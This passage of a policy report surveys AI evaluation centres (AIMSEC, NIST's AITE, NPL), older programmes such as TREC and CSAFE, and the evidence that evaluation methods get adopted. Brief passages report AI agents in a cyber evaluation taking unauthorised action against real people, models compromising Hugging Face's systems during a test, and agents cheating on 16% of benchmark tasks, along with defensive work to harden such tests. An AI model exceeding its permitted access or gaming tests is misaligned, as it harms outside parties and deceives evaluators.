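The team tried its ideas on models that identify radio signals. It released a program that generates artificial signals and used another tool, CODEX, to check whether a dataset covers the conditions a model will meet. CODEX divides each property of a signal, such as its frequency, bandwidth or noise level, into ranges. It then looks at combinations, such as a low frequency with a high noise level:

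$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{pairs of conditions that appear in the data}}{\text{all possible pairs}}$$

The researchers compared two datasets of 1.1 million signals each. The one that used the full range of conditions had a coverage of 1, while the one that used narrower ranges had a coverage of 0.175.

A hospital could use the same check. If it sorts records by three departments and three lengths, there are nine combinations. A sample of 300 short and medium-length records from internal medicine covers two of the nine, or 22%, and adding 3,000 more of the same kind would not change that. Coverage shows which combinations the test leaves out, but not how well a tool performs on any combination or which combinations matter most.

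CODEX can also compare training data with test data by calculating the share of combinations in one that are missing from the other. In the radio example, a model did worse on signals unlike those in its training data. A tester can therefore choose familiar cases to check whether a model has learned its task, or unfamiliar ones to see how it performs when conditions change.

#### What became of it

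Freeman and colleagues judged that a harness for standard classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, was fairly straightforward to build, but that language models needed more research because one model can do many tasks and testers have to weigh competing results. They surveyed existing methods for testing language models and wrote training material. They did not distinguish a language model from the larger system around it, but advised later researchers to do so.

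Virginia Tech planned to continue the work with a naval research centre at Dahlgren and the department's Chief Digital and AI Office. There seems to be no later public account of the harness in routine use, although military testers may use it without saying so. The project's clearest results are therefore the smaller products that others can use separately, such as the signal generator and the training material. The team also recommended that the department keep private datasets for testing language models, because developers would probably train on all public data, a problem that NIST later tried to solve.

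### NIST's tests on hidden data

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) on 27 July 2026. Organisations with data nobody else can access submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a model goes through the following steps:

1. The developer asks to take part and accepts the participation agreement and the evaluation plan.
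2. It adapts the model to NIST's programming interface, so that the test software can send it inputs and read its answers.
3. The model joins a queue. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as its capacity allows.
4. NIST runs the model in a closed environment on data that the developer has never seen. It protects both the model and the data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.
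5. NIST scores the answers with the measures it uses for every model on that task.
6. It publishes the results under the model's name, with the dataset, task, measure, score and uncertainty.

The first three tasks use vision language models, which take images and text as input. One concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons and may serve as parts of a quantum computer. Another uses genomics data, and the third, on public safety, uses video events.

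NIST (2026) said in its road map that AITE launched with results from a single model. One model's scores can show that the system works, but they don't let a buyer compare models. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that the first set of evaluations would start in August. NIST plans to add a leaderboard and hopes to reach hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the later phases.

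Defense One describes AITE as focused on safety and places it alongside CAISI's voluntary agreements with AI developers. AITE's first tasks measure whether a model can analyse images, which is only part of safety. A model could read genomics data perfectly and still help someone misuse the data. CAISI shares many results only with the developer, while AITE promises in its rules to publish scores.

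#### Why hide the data?

Hidden data prevents contamination. Suppose a model would get 70% of new questions right but has memorised a fifth of a public test. Its score will be

$$0.2\times 100\% + 0.8\times 70\% = 76\%$$

Those six points could rank the model above a better one. If the data's owner has never released it and it never leaves NIST, no developer can have trained on it, so no model gains the extra points.

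Keeping the test data secret doesn't remove every advantage. A developer may have trained on very similar public images. A developer that submits many versions of a model can also learn from the scores which changes help on this particular test, even without seeing the data. NIST could reduce that risk by limiting how often a developer may submit or by replacing some of the data.

When test data is hidden, outsiders can't look for mistakes in it. If 5% of the answers in a hidden test are wrong, a perfect model will score 95%, and its developer may waste months looking for a fault in the model. If the test were public, somebody would probably notice the wrong answers. Hiding the data also prevents a hospital from checking whether the test records resemble its own, and a developer whose model scores badly can't see which cases caused the low score. NIST warns users not to expect similar performance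 on new data and tasks, which is sensible advice while AITE has only a few datasets and tasks.

The people who supply the data could also have an interest in the result. A company might offer a dataset very like the one it used to train its own model, and the public could not detect this. NIST can check because it holds the data, but the public has to trust that it does. NIST could earn some of that trust by publishing a few examples from each dataset, describing how experts chose the right answers, and releasing old test data once it has a replacement.

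Stanford's AI measurement laboratory (Stanford AIMS) runs the Measurement Data Bank, a public collection of results on individual test questions that includes more than a million entries on reasoning. It also provides software for analysing these results. From September to November 2026, the laboratory held the *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, in which teams could train on public data and then submitted a program to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The platform ran each program on recorded answers that the laboratory had never released.

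The contest used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a program gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, it scores 0.04 when the answer is correct and 0.64 when it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The ten best teams have to publish their code to appear in the final ranking, so other researchers can examine the methods even though the test answers stay hidden.

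#### Could a hospital supply the data?

A hospital could gain a lot by providing data to AITE. It would write the omission task once, and NIST would test leading models on the hospital's records, so the hospital would not have to build a harness. But NIST plans to choose early datasets partly by how easily it can add them. Clearly labelled images are easier to add than patient notes, where two clinicians may disagree about what matters, so the most useful tests for a hospital could come late.

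The rules on sensitive data also need clarifying. According to the website, everything participants submit will be protected as controlled unclassified information, but the road map lists adequate security for such information as a feature of the finished programme. A hospital should find out which protections already exist before it sends any records, and it would also have to meet its own privacy duties.

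### A proposed network of cyber test sites

Testing an AI agent's hacking skills safely requires a cyber range, an isolated network with copies of real software for the agent to attack. In a policy memo of 7 October 2026, Eric Heim, Vyas Sekar and AIMSEC's research director, Ramayya Krishnan, proposed a national network of ranges. Accredited sites would evaluate software under shared rules and support organisations that can't afford testing, according to CMU AIMSEC. The memo calls the network "federated", which suggests that separate organisations would run the sites instead of one federal laboratory.

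The danger of such tests had become clear in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the same month, OpenAI revealed that its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test, as CSIS's *Red Kraken* recounts. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that US agencies responded to the wider problem with voluntary advice on securing test environments and on independent testing. Accreditation could make some of that advice binding on the sites in the network, though not on developers that test their models elsewhere. For example, it could require each site to show that its isolation works before it tests a powerful agent.

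The sites would send verified findings to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July 2026. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle collects AI-generated vulnerability reports and passes selected ones to an older platform called VINCE. Coordinators there help the software's maker fix a flaw before the public learns the details.

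A small company that sells appointment software to clinics might use the network to check its product for flaws. A nearby site installs a copy of the software on its range and lets an AI agent search it. The agent reports five flaws, and the site's staff reproduce two and find that the other three are false alarms. They send the two real flaws to Gold Eagle, which passes them to VINCE, and the company repairs the software before attackers find them. Verification by the site matters because an agent can produce reports much faster than a small company can check them.

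This arrangement would give Carnegie Mellon a role at several points. Its Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE and, according to The Record, helped the government build Gold Eagle's intake platform. The institute has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, so the university knows the work well, but it could also gain influence and funding from a network built around its own platform. A separate body should therefore decide which sites qualify, particularly if Carnegie Mellon applies to run one.

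Several sites could test more software than one, and staff at a local site may understand local hospitals or power companies better. But each site is another place where isolation could fail or a dangerous finding could leak. The network's safety would depend on its least secure site, which is a reason to start with a few sites and add others after inspections. The network would also need funding to cover organisations that can't pay, or its main users could be those that can already buy tests.

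### Webinars, workshops and the consortium

Software and test sites don't help much if an organisation's staff can't judge what to test. In autumn 2025, AIMSEC held webinars on the general principles of evaluation (September), evaluation in financial services (October) and evaluation in health care (November). The health care webinar covered clinical validation, safety benchmarks and regulation. A hospital's quality manager could learn from such a webinar why a tool's score on exam questions is a poor reason to buy it for writing summaries.

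NIST reaches larger audiences through webinars. One on international AI standards in March 2026 had more than 1,700 registrations, and one on measuring AI agents the following month had more than 1,000. NIST also planned online discussions with the White House science office on what prevents organisations in health care, finance and education from adopting AI. Participants would describe adoptions that worked and ones that failed, and CAISI would use their answers to plan evaluation projects.

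Workshops can produce resources for people who didn't attend. Virginia Tech hosted a workshop on 4 September 2024 where its researchers demonstrated CODEX and NIST's experts explained the theory behind it. Freeman and colleagues report that 29 people registered and 21 came, from 14 organisations. One result was a collection of research on the method, which NIST hosts on its website. AIMSEC's October 2026 workshop with Microsoft Research was much larger, with 120 people. If it leads to a written standard for evaluating agents, outsiders can later check whether contracts and test reports refer to that standard.

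These attendance figures don't show whether anyone uses the methods. Some people register and don't come, and others come out of curiosity or to meet potential customers. A bank's analyst may learn to calculate a margin of error but not use it at work because nobody there wants one. Even a change in practice after a webinar is weak evidence by itself that the webinar caused it, because people who sign up may already have been planning to improve their tests.

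AIMSEC could learn more by asking participating hospitals, six months after the health webinar, for their test plans from before and after it. If the webinar has more applicants than places, AIMSEC could allocate the places by lottery and compare the hospitals that got one with those that didn't. The difference in how many test for omissions would show what the webinar had changed, though the sample might be small.

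The membership count of NIST's AI Consortium is similarly hard to interpret. More than 290 organisations belonged to it in March 2026, but one may have sent an engineer to every meeting while another only signed the agreement. A list of the tests that members developed together, and of the organisations that now run them, would be more informative than the number of members.

### Students and staff who take methods with them

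People who move between organisations can pass on methods more thoroughly than a webinar can. An engineer who has spent two years building tests knows which shortcuts fail and can adapt a method to a new employer's data. Universities have an advantage because they already train such people. Stanford AIMS, for example, has written a textbook on AI measurement and teaches a course from it. Students can practise with its software and in its competitions. A graduate who joins a hospital supplier could introduce proper sampling there even if the supplier has never heard of the laboratory.

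Practitioners also bring practical problems to researchers. Major Gabrielle Nesburg, a US Army officer, came to Carnegie Mellon on a fellowship with an idea for using AI agents in cyber defence. The agents are meant to help defenders respond as quickly as automated attackers while keeping a structured plan for what intelligence to collect. Anand Rao, one of AIMSEC's professors, mentored her, and Krishnan also helped. Carnegie Mellon credits its own environment with turning the idea into an operational prototype.

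Nesburg's project shows that an officer can leave the university with a usable prototype. But the prototype is an AI system, and AIMSEC's task is to improve how people test such systems. The fellowship would be evidence that AIMSEC is doing this if the Army also adopted a way to measure how often the agents collect the wrong information, and used the results to decide when to trust them.

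## What studies of older research centres found

AIMSEC and the NPL centre are too new for anyone to have studied how their methods fare over years of use. But the US government has paid for comparable programmes since the 1970s, in fields from search engines to fingerprints, and researchers have tried to find out whether anyone used the results. The main difficulty is working out what would have happened without the programme, since a company that adopts a centre's test might have developed a similar one anyway.

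### Shared tests for search engines

In the late 1980s, Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic search at Cornell, urged the online database company DIALOG to adopt some of his methods for ranking results. DIALOG was reluctant because nobody had tested the methods on large collections. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010).

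NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started TREC in 1992 with about 750,000 documents and 25 participating organisations. A yearly round works roughly like this:

1. NIST gives universities and companies the same documents and search requests.
2. The participants run their own systems and send back ranked lists of results.
3. NIST pools the top results from all the systems, and assessors judge which of them are relevant.
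4. NIST scores every system by the same measures, and the participants meet to discuss what worked and what failed.
5. NIST releases the requests and judgments so that others can reuse them.

Pooling made the test practical. Nobody could read 750,000 documents for each request, but the top 100 results from 25 systems come to at most 2,500. But a new system gets no credit for finding a relevant document that every earlier system missed.

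Some direct evidence shows that TREC's work reached products. Eric Brewer of Berkeley based the Inktomi search engine on a formula that another Berkeley researcher had published at TREC. NIST quotes IBM's statement that taking part in TREC had helped improve its products and services. TREC's evaluation methods also spread beyond the yearly event. In the survey by Rowe and colleagues, 66 of 93 US researchers had used them on other data.

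Search systems also improved quickly. Cornell's improved by 20% to 25% each year on TREC's main task, measured on the original 1992 collection. Using the same collection makes results comparable across years, but developers may have learned its quirks.

### What was TREC worth?

NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to study the economic effects that TREC had from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues, mostly based at RTI, estimated that every dollar spent on the programme brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits, compared with a world in which nobody set up anything like TREC.

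They first considered asking researchers how much more their work would have cost in that world. Many couldn't say, and some companies said they would have done different research. The team therefore asked people directly what TREC had been worth to their organisations, through a series of yes-or-no questions known as a bidding game. The amount in each question came from a formula:

$$Y=(M+N\times R\times V\times P)\times X$$

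*M* is the yearly fee for joining an organisation that distributes language data, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. *N* is the number of search researchers in the organisation, *R* is the share of them the respondent could speak for, *V* is the yearly cost of one researcher (about $146,000) and *X* is the number of years they had used TREC. *P* started at 50% and rose or fell with each answer.

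For example, a respondent who could speak for all ten search researchers at a company that had used TREC for ten years was first asked whether TREC had contributed at least $9.3 million. The amount then fell to $5.7 million if the respondent said no, or rose to $12.2 million if the respondent said yes. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the starting amount can influence the final answer in such games. Here the starting amount was higher for organisations with more researchers, so the method partly assumed that TREC was worth more to them.

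The team received 404 responses and analysed the 93 from people at US organisations. It had recruited respondents through the mailing lists of TREC and of a professional society for search research, and 77 of the 93 had attended a TREC workshop. The lower ratio, 3.35, includes only the benefits these 93 people reported. For the higher ratio, the team assumed that organisations that didn't reply gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did. This is doubtful because people who got little from TREC had less reason to reply.

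A few large companies also account for most of the total. Private firms reported $90 million of the $105 million in benefits, and the highest single valuation was $27.6 million. The table uses the study's yearly figures to show how much the ratio depends on such choices. Amounts are in millions of 2009 dollars and are not discounted for time, so the first ratio differs slightly from 3.35.

| Assumption | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
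|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own figures | 105.1 | 30.0 | 3.5 |
| The same, without the highest valuation | 77.5 | 30.0 | 2.6 |
| Universities and government laboratories only | 14.8 | 30.0 | 0.5 |
| Someone else starts an equally good programme in 1997 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 1.9 |

The last row matters because Rowe and colleagues thought another government agency might eventually have created something similar. TREC would then deserve credit only for the years before that, and its net benefit would fall from $75 million to about $6 million.

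The cost estimate is probably too low, since it leaves out the time participants spent on the tests. The benefit estimate leaves out the benefits to people who use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, but the team considered this figure too subjective to convert into a monetary value. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC but said it had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies.

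TREC was probably worth its cost, because even the lower benefit-to-cost ratio would fall below 1 only if respondents had overstated TREC's value more than threefold. The exact ratio is very uncertain, though, and is not a sound basis for predicting the return on an AI centre.

### Centres that companies pay to join

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives companies a more formal role in its Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers. Member companies typically sit on an advisory board that votes on which projects to fund. NSF provides initial funding and a set of rules, but membership fees are the main source of income at one centre at NC State University. In return, its members get royalty-free licences to the centre's inventions and a chance to recruit its students.

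Suppose 15 hospitals each paid $50,000 a year to join a centre for testing medical AI. Together they would have $750,000 a year to spend and could vote to test the AI for omissions rather than exam knowledge, but a hospital that couldn't afford the fee would have no vote.

Traditionally, each centre also had an outside evaluator, who attended board meetings and surveyed members and researchers. The evaluator could warn a centre that its members were losing interest before they stopped paying. A team at NC State combined the results across the programme. The programme had more than 50 centres and 750 industry members, according to Grantome's *IUCRC Evaluation Project*, a copy of a federal award record. VentureWell, a non-profit, says in *Industry-University Cooperative Research Centers (IUCRC)* that it now leads the assessment.

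The evaluators found that about two-thirds of "graduated" centres, those that had reached the end of their NSF funding, were still operating. According to Grantome's record of this work, the survivors supported themselves in several ways. The two-thirds figure excludes centres that closed before they graduated. If ten centres open, four close early and four of the other six survive, the survival rate is 67% among graduates but 40% among all ten. Survival also shows only that somebody kept paying for a centre, perhaps as much for access to students as for research.

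In a separate study of economic impact, 16 beneficiaries listed effects worth $1.2 billion that they attributed at least partly to the programme. The centres' share could be much smaller, for example $120 million if they deserved a tenth of the credit. The evaluators also looked for successes. In NC State University's *Economic Impact Assessment*, they ask for the names of firms that seem to have benefited already, such as through lower costs or higher sales.

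Studying a centre's successes is a reasonable way to find large benefits, because returns on research are very uneven. Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and found that the top 10% of cases captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. A few successes could therefore account for most of what a programme achieves. But a company can't tell from these successes how likely it is to benefit from joining a centre.

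Roessner, Manrique and Park (2010), in *The Economic Impact of Engineering Research Centers*, used another method to study a related NSF programme. To estimate regional effects, they modelled how a centre's spending passes through the local economy, then added the impact of its start-up companies and licensing income. The spending estimate would be much the same if the university had spent the money on something other than research, so it doesn't measure whether anyone used the research.

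### Why crime laboratories were slow to change

The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE) is the older centre most like AIMSEC. NIST funded it from 2015 to strengthen the statistical basis for evidence such as fingerprints, shoe marks and cartridge cases. Iowa State University led it, and Carnegie Mellon was one of its six main partners (Carriquiry, 2020, *Research and Training in CSAFE*).

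CSAFE's researchers had published more than 100 articles by 2024, and more than 11,000 people had enrolled in its courses and events, according to Ommen, VanderPlas and Pierson (2024), in *Federal Budget Cuts Leave Forensic Science Projects Unfinished, Student Researchers Defunded*. It had also tested its tools with several laboratories, including those of the US Secret Service and Miami-Dade County.

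There is much less evidence of routine use. Nine years after CSAFE began, Ommen and colleagues described its algorithms for comparing firearms evidence as "ready to be transitioned to lab use". They didn't mention any laboratory that already used the algorithms in casework, although some of them had worked with CSAFE and were arguing for its funding, which gave them good reason to mention one.

A survey of fingerprint examiners gives a better view of what happened in laboratories. Examiners traditionally report that a particular finger made a print. Many statisticians want them to report probabilistically, which means acknowledging that the print could have another source. In *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, a CSAFE-funded study, Swofford, Cole and King (2021) invited about 1,700 examiners to describe their practice in 2018. They received 301 completed surveys, of which 247 included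 the wording the examiner used in reports.

Only 6 of the 247 samples of examiners' wording (2%) were probabilistic. Thirty examiners believed their wording was probabilistic, but Swofford and colleagues classified 26 of those samples as traditional. Asking examiners whether they had adopted the new practice would have produced a rate of 12% instead of 2%.

Among examiners who reported traditionally, 58% thought the change was wrong for their field and 32% thought it was right. Opponents mainly feared that it would confuse juries. Others thought the statistical models weren't ready, or that defence lawyers would exploit any admission of doubt. The worry about juries has some basis, since *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* notes that lay people often find probabilistic conclusions harder to interpret.

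Fewer than one in five of those invited completed the survey, so their views may not be typical. The survey also took place only three years after CSAFE began, with no earlier survey for comparison. It can therefore show that practice was still traditional in 2018, but not whether CSAFE had begun to change it.

#### Free software with few users

The history of FRStat, a program that calculates statistical support for a fingerprint comparison, suggests that persuading examiners would not have been enough. Henry Swofford developed it for the US military's forensic laboratory, where he was on the staff, and the laboratory has used it since 2017. The program is free, but Swofford said in an article from the National Institute of Justice's *slow steady march towards more reliable forensic science* that it had not spread widely.

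*First impressions matter* discusses more practical reasons why laboratories have not adopted such tools. These include the need for software updates and support, a business model to pay for them, training, and consent to use fingerprints as data for the model. A crime laboratory with a backlog of cases may reasonably avoid a program that nobody has promised to maintain.

Laboratories also face practical obstacles to testing their own staff. Many examiners told CSAFE's researchers that blind proficiency tests, in which examiners work on a made-up case without knowing that it is a test, are hard to arrange and take up scarce time. Individual examiners may also not be free to change their practice. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* suggests that laboratory policies may affect the conclusions examiners report, so a centre may have to persuade managers too.

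#### When the funding stopped

NIST renewed CSAFE's funding in 2020, providing $20 million for five more years, with UC Irvine among the partners. It ended the funding on 31 May 2024, a year early, after its own budget fell by 8%. CSAFE had 28 active projects at the time, and more than 40 students were working on them.

CSAFE was still operating in 2025, when it announced workshops, courses and a new algorithm for comparing tool marks. But a laboratory considering its software in 2024 had good reason to ask who would fix it in 2027.

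CSAFE's early end also makes it harder to judge. Courts in Illinois and Maryland had recently limited or excluded firearms testimony because examiners' error rates were uncertain, which gave laboratories a stronger reason to want CSAFE's methods. With another five years of funding, the centre might have achieved more.

### When buyers require the test

NIST's face recognition tests have had a clearer effect on purchasing. NIST has tested commercial software since 2000 and has accepted new versions continuously since 2017. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs it keeps private and publishes the error rates under each developer's name.

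In 2022, Virginia made NIST's test results a condition for police use of facial recognition. State officials may approve a product only if it scored at least 98% true positives on a relevant dataset, with little variation between demographic groups. The law doesn't ensure that a product works as well on blurred images from shop cameras, or prevent police officers from putting too much trust in a match that looks correct.

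The effect on the products is harder to establish. In 2014, the best software failed to find the right person in about 4% of NIST's searches of a large database. By 2018 the figure was 0.2%. Developers could see how they ranked against their rivals, which gave them a reason to improve. But neural networks greatly improved all kinds of image recognition in the same years, and NIST itself attributed most of the gain to them. Nobody can separate the two effects without a comparison group of developers who had neural networks but no public test.

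### Does research take 17 years to reach practice?

In 2000, Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren estimated that it takes an average of 17 years for 14% of original medical research to benefit patients. People who write about the slow spread of research often quote this estimate.

This figure is the sum of separate delays. Getting a paper accepted, published and indexed took a little over a year. The findings took roughly another six years to reach reviews and textbooks, and about nine more passed before half of the eligible patients received the treatment or test. The last estimate came from nine procedures, including flu vaccination and mammography.

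The length of the lag depends heavily on where the count starts and stops. If Balas and Boren had stopped counting when a tenth of patients were receiving a procedure, the lag would have been shorter. Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed the research on such lags in 2011 and found that studies had used different start and end points, so even those that reported 17 years were not necessarily measuring the same interval.

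An average lag also tends to leave out research that nobody has used yet. Suppose doctors adopt one new method after 5 years and another after 15, but still haven't adopted two others after 20. The average lag for the adopted methods is 10 years, but half of the four methods have already gone unused for twice that long. The survival curves that AIMSEC's researchers used for chatbot conversations would handle this better, because they include the unadopted methods.

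A shorter lag isn't always better, because some early findings turn out to be wrong, and doctors who wait for a second trial may spare their patients a useless treatment. The 17-year figure is best treated as a reminder that publication is an early step, not as a forecast of how long an AI test will take to reach practice.

### Which features went with use

| Programme | Influence of users | Repeated public tests | Source of money | Strongest sign of use |
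|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Participants suggest new topics | Every year | Several agencies | Search companies reported large savings |
| NSF centres | Members vote on projects | Not a standard feature | Membership fees and NSF | Two-thirds of graduated centres survived |
| CSAFE | Laboratories tried out tools | Not its main work | Mainly NIST | Trials in several laboratories |
| Face recognition tests | Developers choose when to submit | Continuous | Government | Virginia made the results a condition of approval |

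Letting users influence the topics probably helps, because they are unlikely to vote for a method they would never use. But it doesn't guarantee that every topic will matter to them. At TREC, 11 of the 25 people who used the spam tests rated them "not very important" for their research, compared with none of the 62 who used the web search tests.

Repeated tests give developers a reason to come back and let buyers compare products over time. They also allow the organisers to correct mistakes and replace topics that have become too easy. TREC had dropped both of its original tasks by 2000 and taken up others.

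Funding can come from several sources and still be stable. DARPA gave TREC no money from 2003 to 2008, but other government agencies contributed about $1 million a year and the tests continued. CSAFE depended far more on NIST, whose budget cut stopped much of CSAFE's work. Even fees don't remove the risk entirely, since in 2026 the National Science Foundation was not accepting proposals for new centres, though it hoped to publish new rules later in the year.

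Four programmes are too few to show which feature brought research into practice, especially since the people expected to use the research had different incentives. TREC and the face recognition tests helped developers build better products and win customers. Under probabilistic reporting, examiners would have to admit doubt in court, where the other side would use it against them. These incentives may explain more than any feature in the table.

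The choice of programmes to study is also biased towards successful ones. NIST is more likely to pay for an economic study of a programme that lasted 18 years than of one that ended after two, and failed centres leave few people to interview. CSAFE is useful partly because it shows what can happen to a productive centre whose methods don't spread quickly.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

TREC could reuse its documents and relevance judgments for years, but an AI centre has to keep paying for new test material because of contamination. AI vendors also keep replacing the models being tested, whereas fingerprint examiners had used much the same method for a century.

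TREC also gave researchers a large collection of data, which most of them lacked. Its influence on web search declined when the search companies' own collections had outgrown NIST's. An AI measurement centre could lose influence in the same way, since the leading AI companies have far more data and computing power than NIST or any university. They may need a neutral referee, but they don't need a centre to supply the basic materials for research.

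One reason hospitals may be easier to persuade than crime laboratories is that few have a long-established way of testing AI that their staff would want to defend. Vendors, however, have a motive similar to the examiners'. A company that publishes a 15% omission rate with a margin of error, rather than only a high exam score, gives its rivals something to quote. Unless buyers demand the same figures from every vendor, the more honest vendors could lose sales.

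The TREC study estimated the value of benefits to researchers, and the NSF studies looked for companies that had saved money or sold more. The largest gap is that neither measured whether tests led buyers to choose better products. AI measurement is supposed to help buyers such as hospitals, and this is what a hospital would most want to know about an AI centre.

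## Evidence on whether AI measurement centres change practice

Nobody has yet shown whether the AI centres help buyers choose better products, partly because the centres' published funding terms require them to report what they produce but not who uses it.

### What the centres have to report

The UK government's contract with NPL has one performance indicator, on which NPL reports every 12 months. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology set these minimums:

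- three research outputs a year;
- three events or other external engagements a year;
- three joint research projects or industry events in total;
- three training or outreach events over the programme, for schools, small firms or local communities (the wording, "must exceed 3 or more", could also mean four).

Over four years, NPL could meet the indicator with 12 research outputs, 12 events, three projects and a few training sessions, though it will probably do much more for £10.5 million. None of the minimums is for the number of organisations that adopt a method, so a paper counts towards the indicator whether or not anyone uses it.

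The public record of AIMSEC's award, as copied by HigherGov, has no numerical targets. The expected results include tools and practices to ensure that people who build AI systems "consistently engineer safe AI systems", but this description gives no way to tell whether AIMSEC has achieved that outcome. Carnegie Mellon's six-monthly reports to NIST may include more detail.

A reasonable defence of counting outputs is that a centre can decide to write a paper or hold a workshop, but it can't make a vendor use a method. If it had to show a certain number of adopters in its first years, it might promote whatever was easiest to adopt.

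Early adoption can also be a mistake. In 2025, researchers affiliated with AIMSEC proposed a way to stop chatbots from abandoning correct answers under pressure, by writing the model's confidence in each answer into the conversation. When some of them tried it on newer models that reason before they answer, it didn't help (*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026). GPT-5.1's average accuracy was 98.3% with the method, 98.5% without it and 98.9% with random confidence figures. If AIMSEC had been judged on adoption, it would have been rewarded for persuading companies to install a method that soon stopped being useful.

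These are good reasons not to set a minimum for adoption, but NPL could still count it. Its yearly report could list each organisation that used one of its methods and what that organisation changed. The first report isn't due until spring 2027, so NPL has time to start the list.

### What AIMSEC has published

AIMSEC's publication page in February 2026 listed ten papers, all from 2025. By July, it listed 14 papers from 2026 and five from 2025 (under a heading that gave the number as six). Only one paper appeared on both lists, so the two lists contain 28 different papers, 14 from each year. The table sorts them roughly by main subject, though several would fit in more than one row.

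| Main subject | 2025 | 2026, to July | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tests and analysing results | 3 | 6 | Estimating rare failures |
| Measuring how models behave | 2 | 3 | The quality of AI advice on online security |
| Building, improving or choosing systems | 4 | 2 | Helping small models with clinical tasks |
| People, data and institutions | 5 | 3 | Public views of AI's risks |
| Total | 14 | 14 | |

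Papers on testing or measuring AI (the top two rows) rose from 5 of 14 to 9 of 14. AIMSEC may have moved closer to its main task, or may have become more selective about which papers it lists.

#### Which papers did the award pay for?

The February page described its papers as the work of "AIMSEC-affiliated faculty", who can also write papers that the NIST award did not fund. The paper on both lists, about predicting workforce trends, is dated 5 November 2024, five weeks after the award began, so most of the research probably predates the award.

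Acknowledgements are a better guide to which papers the award funded. Carnegie Mellon University tells researchers to credit NIST when the award funded their work, for example by paying an author's salary. The July list has 19 papers. Of the 11 examined, nine credit NIST or AIMSEC. The other two, *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models* and *When Documents Disagree* (2026), a study of transplant centres' patient handbooks, credit neither. Depending on the remaining eight, the award helped to fund between 9 and 17 of the 19 papers.

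Even then, NIST's award often paid for only part of the work. Kim and colleagues report that it funded one of the four researchers who developed the method for estimating rare failures, and that the engineering company Bosch funded another. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) credits NIST and AIMSEC alongside the UK AI Security Institute, the trading firm Jane Street and two philanthropic funders. Only five of the nine papers give the award number, so a search for it would miss the other four.

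*Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), one of the nine, is about how AI-written stories adapt to different cultures. Its topic is close to the award's fairness stream, which is absent from the centre's news page, so the fairness research may have continued without publicity.

Of the 11 papers, only the one on test scenarios for banks, by Choong and colleagues, is known to have NIST co-authors. NIST staff may have helped with other papers in ways that don't lead to authorship.

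Dividing AIMSEC's $6 million award by 28 papers, which gives about $214,000 each, is a poor way to measure cost because the award didn't pay for all the papers and also had to cover software, training and events.

#### Research that testers could use now

Testers could apply some of the papers' advice without much further development. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks* reports that AI agents could cheat on 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks. The researchers built a program in which one AI looks for ways to cheat and another repairs the test. On the Terminal Bench benchmark, the repairs cut the success rate of known tricks from 50% to 39%, and that of attacks by stronger models without hints from 39% to 17%. Agents could still solve the repaired tasks without cheating.

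*The Model Says Walk* (2026) concerns questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, where the car has to be present. The researchers also wrote versions without the requirement, in which walking would be fine. An AI grader that was told what the original questions were testing marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered versions as wrong. It made no mistakes when it was given only the question, the correct answer and the response. A hospital that uses an AI model to grade summaries could check its grading instructions for the same problem in an afternoon.

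*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) is more useful to people choosing a model. The researchers asked five models 270 real users' questions about online security, ten times each. Llama 4's answers were the most consistent but the worst on average, scoring 6.7 out of 10 against 8.7 for GPT 5.5. A buyer who tested only consistency would therefore have chosen the lowest-scoring model.

A hospital's patients may also differ from those in a test in ways that nobody recorded. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a method for estimating how much worse a model could do because of such differences. On altered mathematics problems, the standard correction, which uses only observed differences, made models look better than they were. The new method gives a worst case, but testers have to judge how large the hidden differences might be.

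### Signs of use

Some uses of this research would be publicly visible. If Terminal Bench's maintainers adopted the repairs, the change would appear in the benchmark's code. But a hospital that rewrote its instructions to an AI grader would have no reason to tell anyone, so AIMSEC might never find out.

CMU AIMSEC's record of its activities up to October 2026 lists no company, hospital or agency that changed how it tests AI. The closest case is a May 2025 news item about AI tools that help transplant centres write clearer material for patients. Transplant centres supplied their handbooks for *When Documents Disagree*, but this research uses AI to examine handbooks, so a centre that rewrote its handbook as a result would not have adopted a way to test AI.

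Other possible traces are also faint:

- **NIST guidance.** There is little sign of AIMSEC's research in NIST's newer documents, though the guidelines on benchmarks and TEVV-Athlon are still drafts.
- **NIST's tests.** Participation in ARIA and AITE reflects interest in NIST's own programmes, not in AIMSEC's methods.
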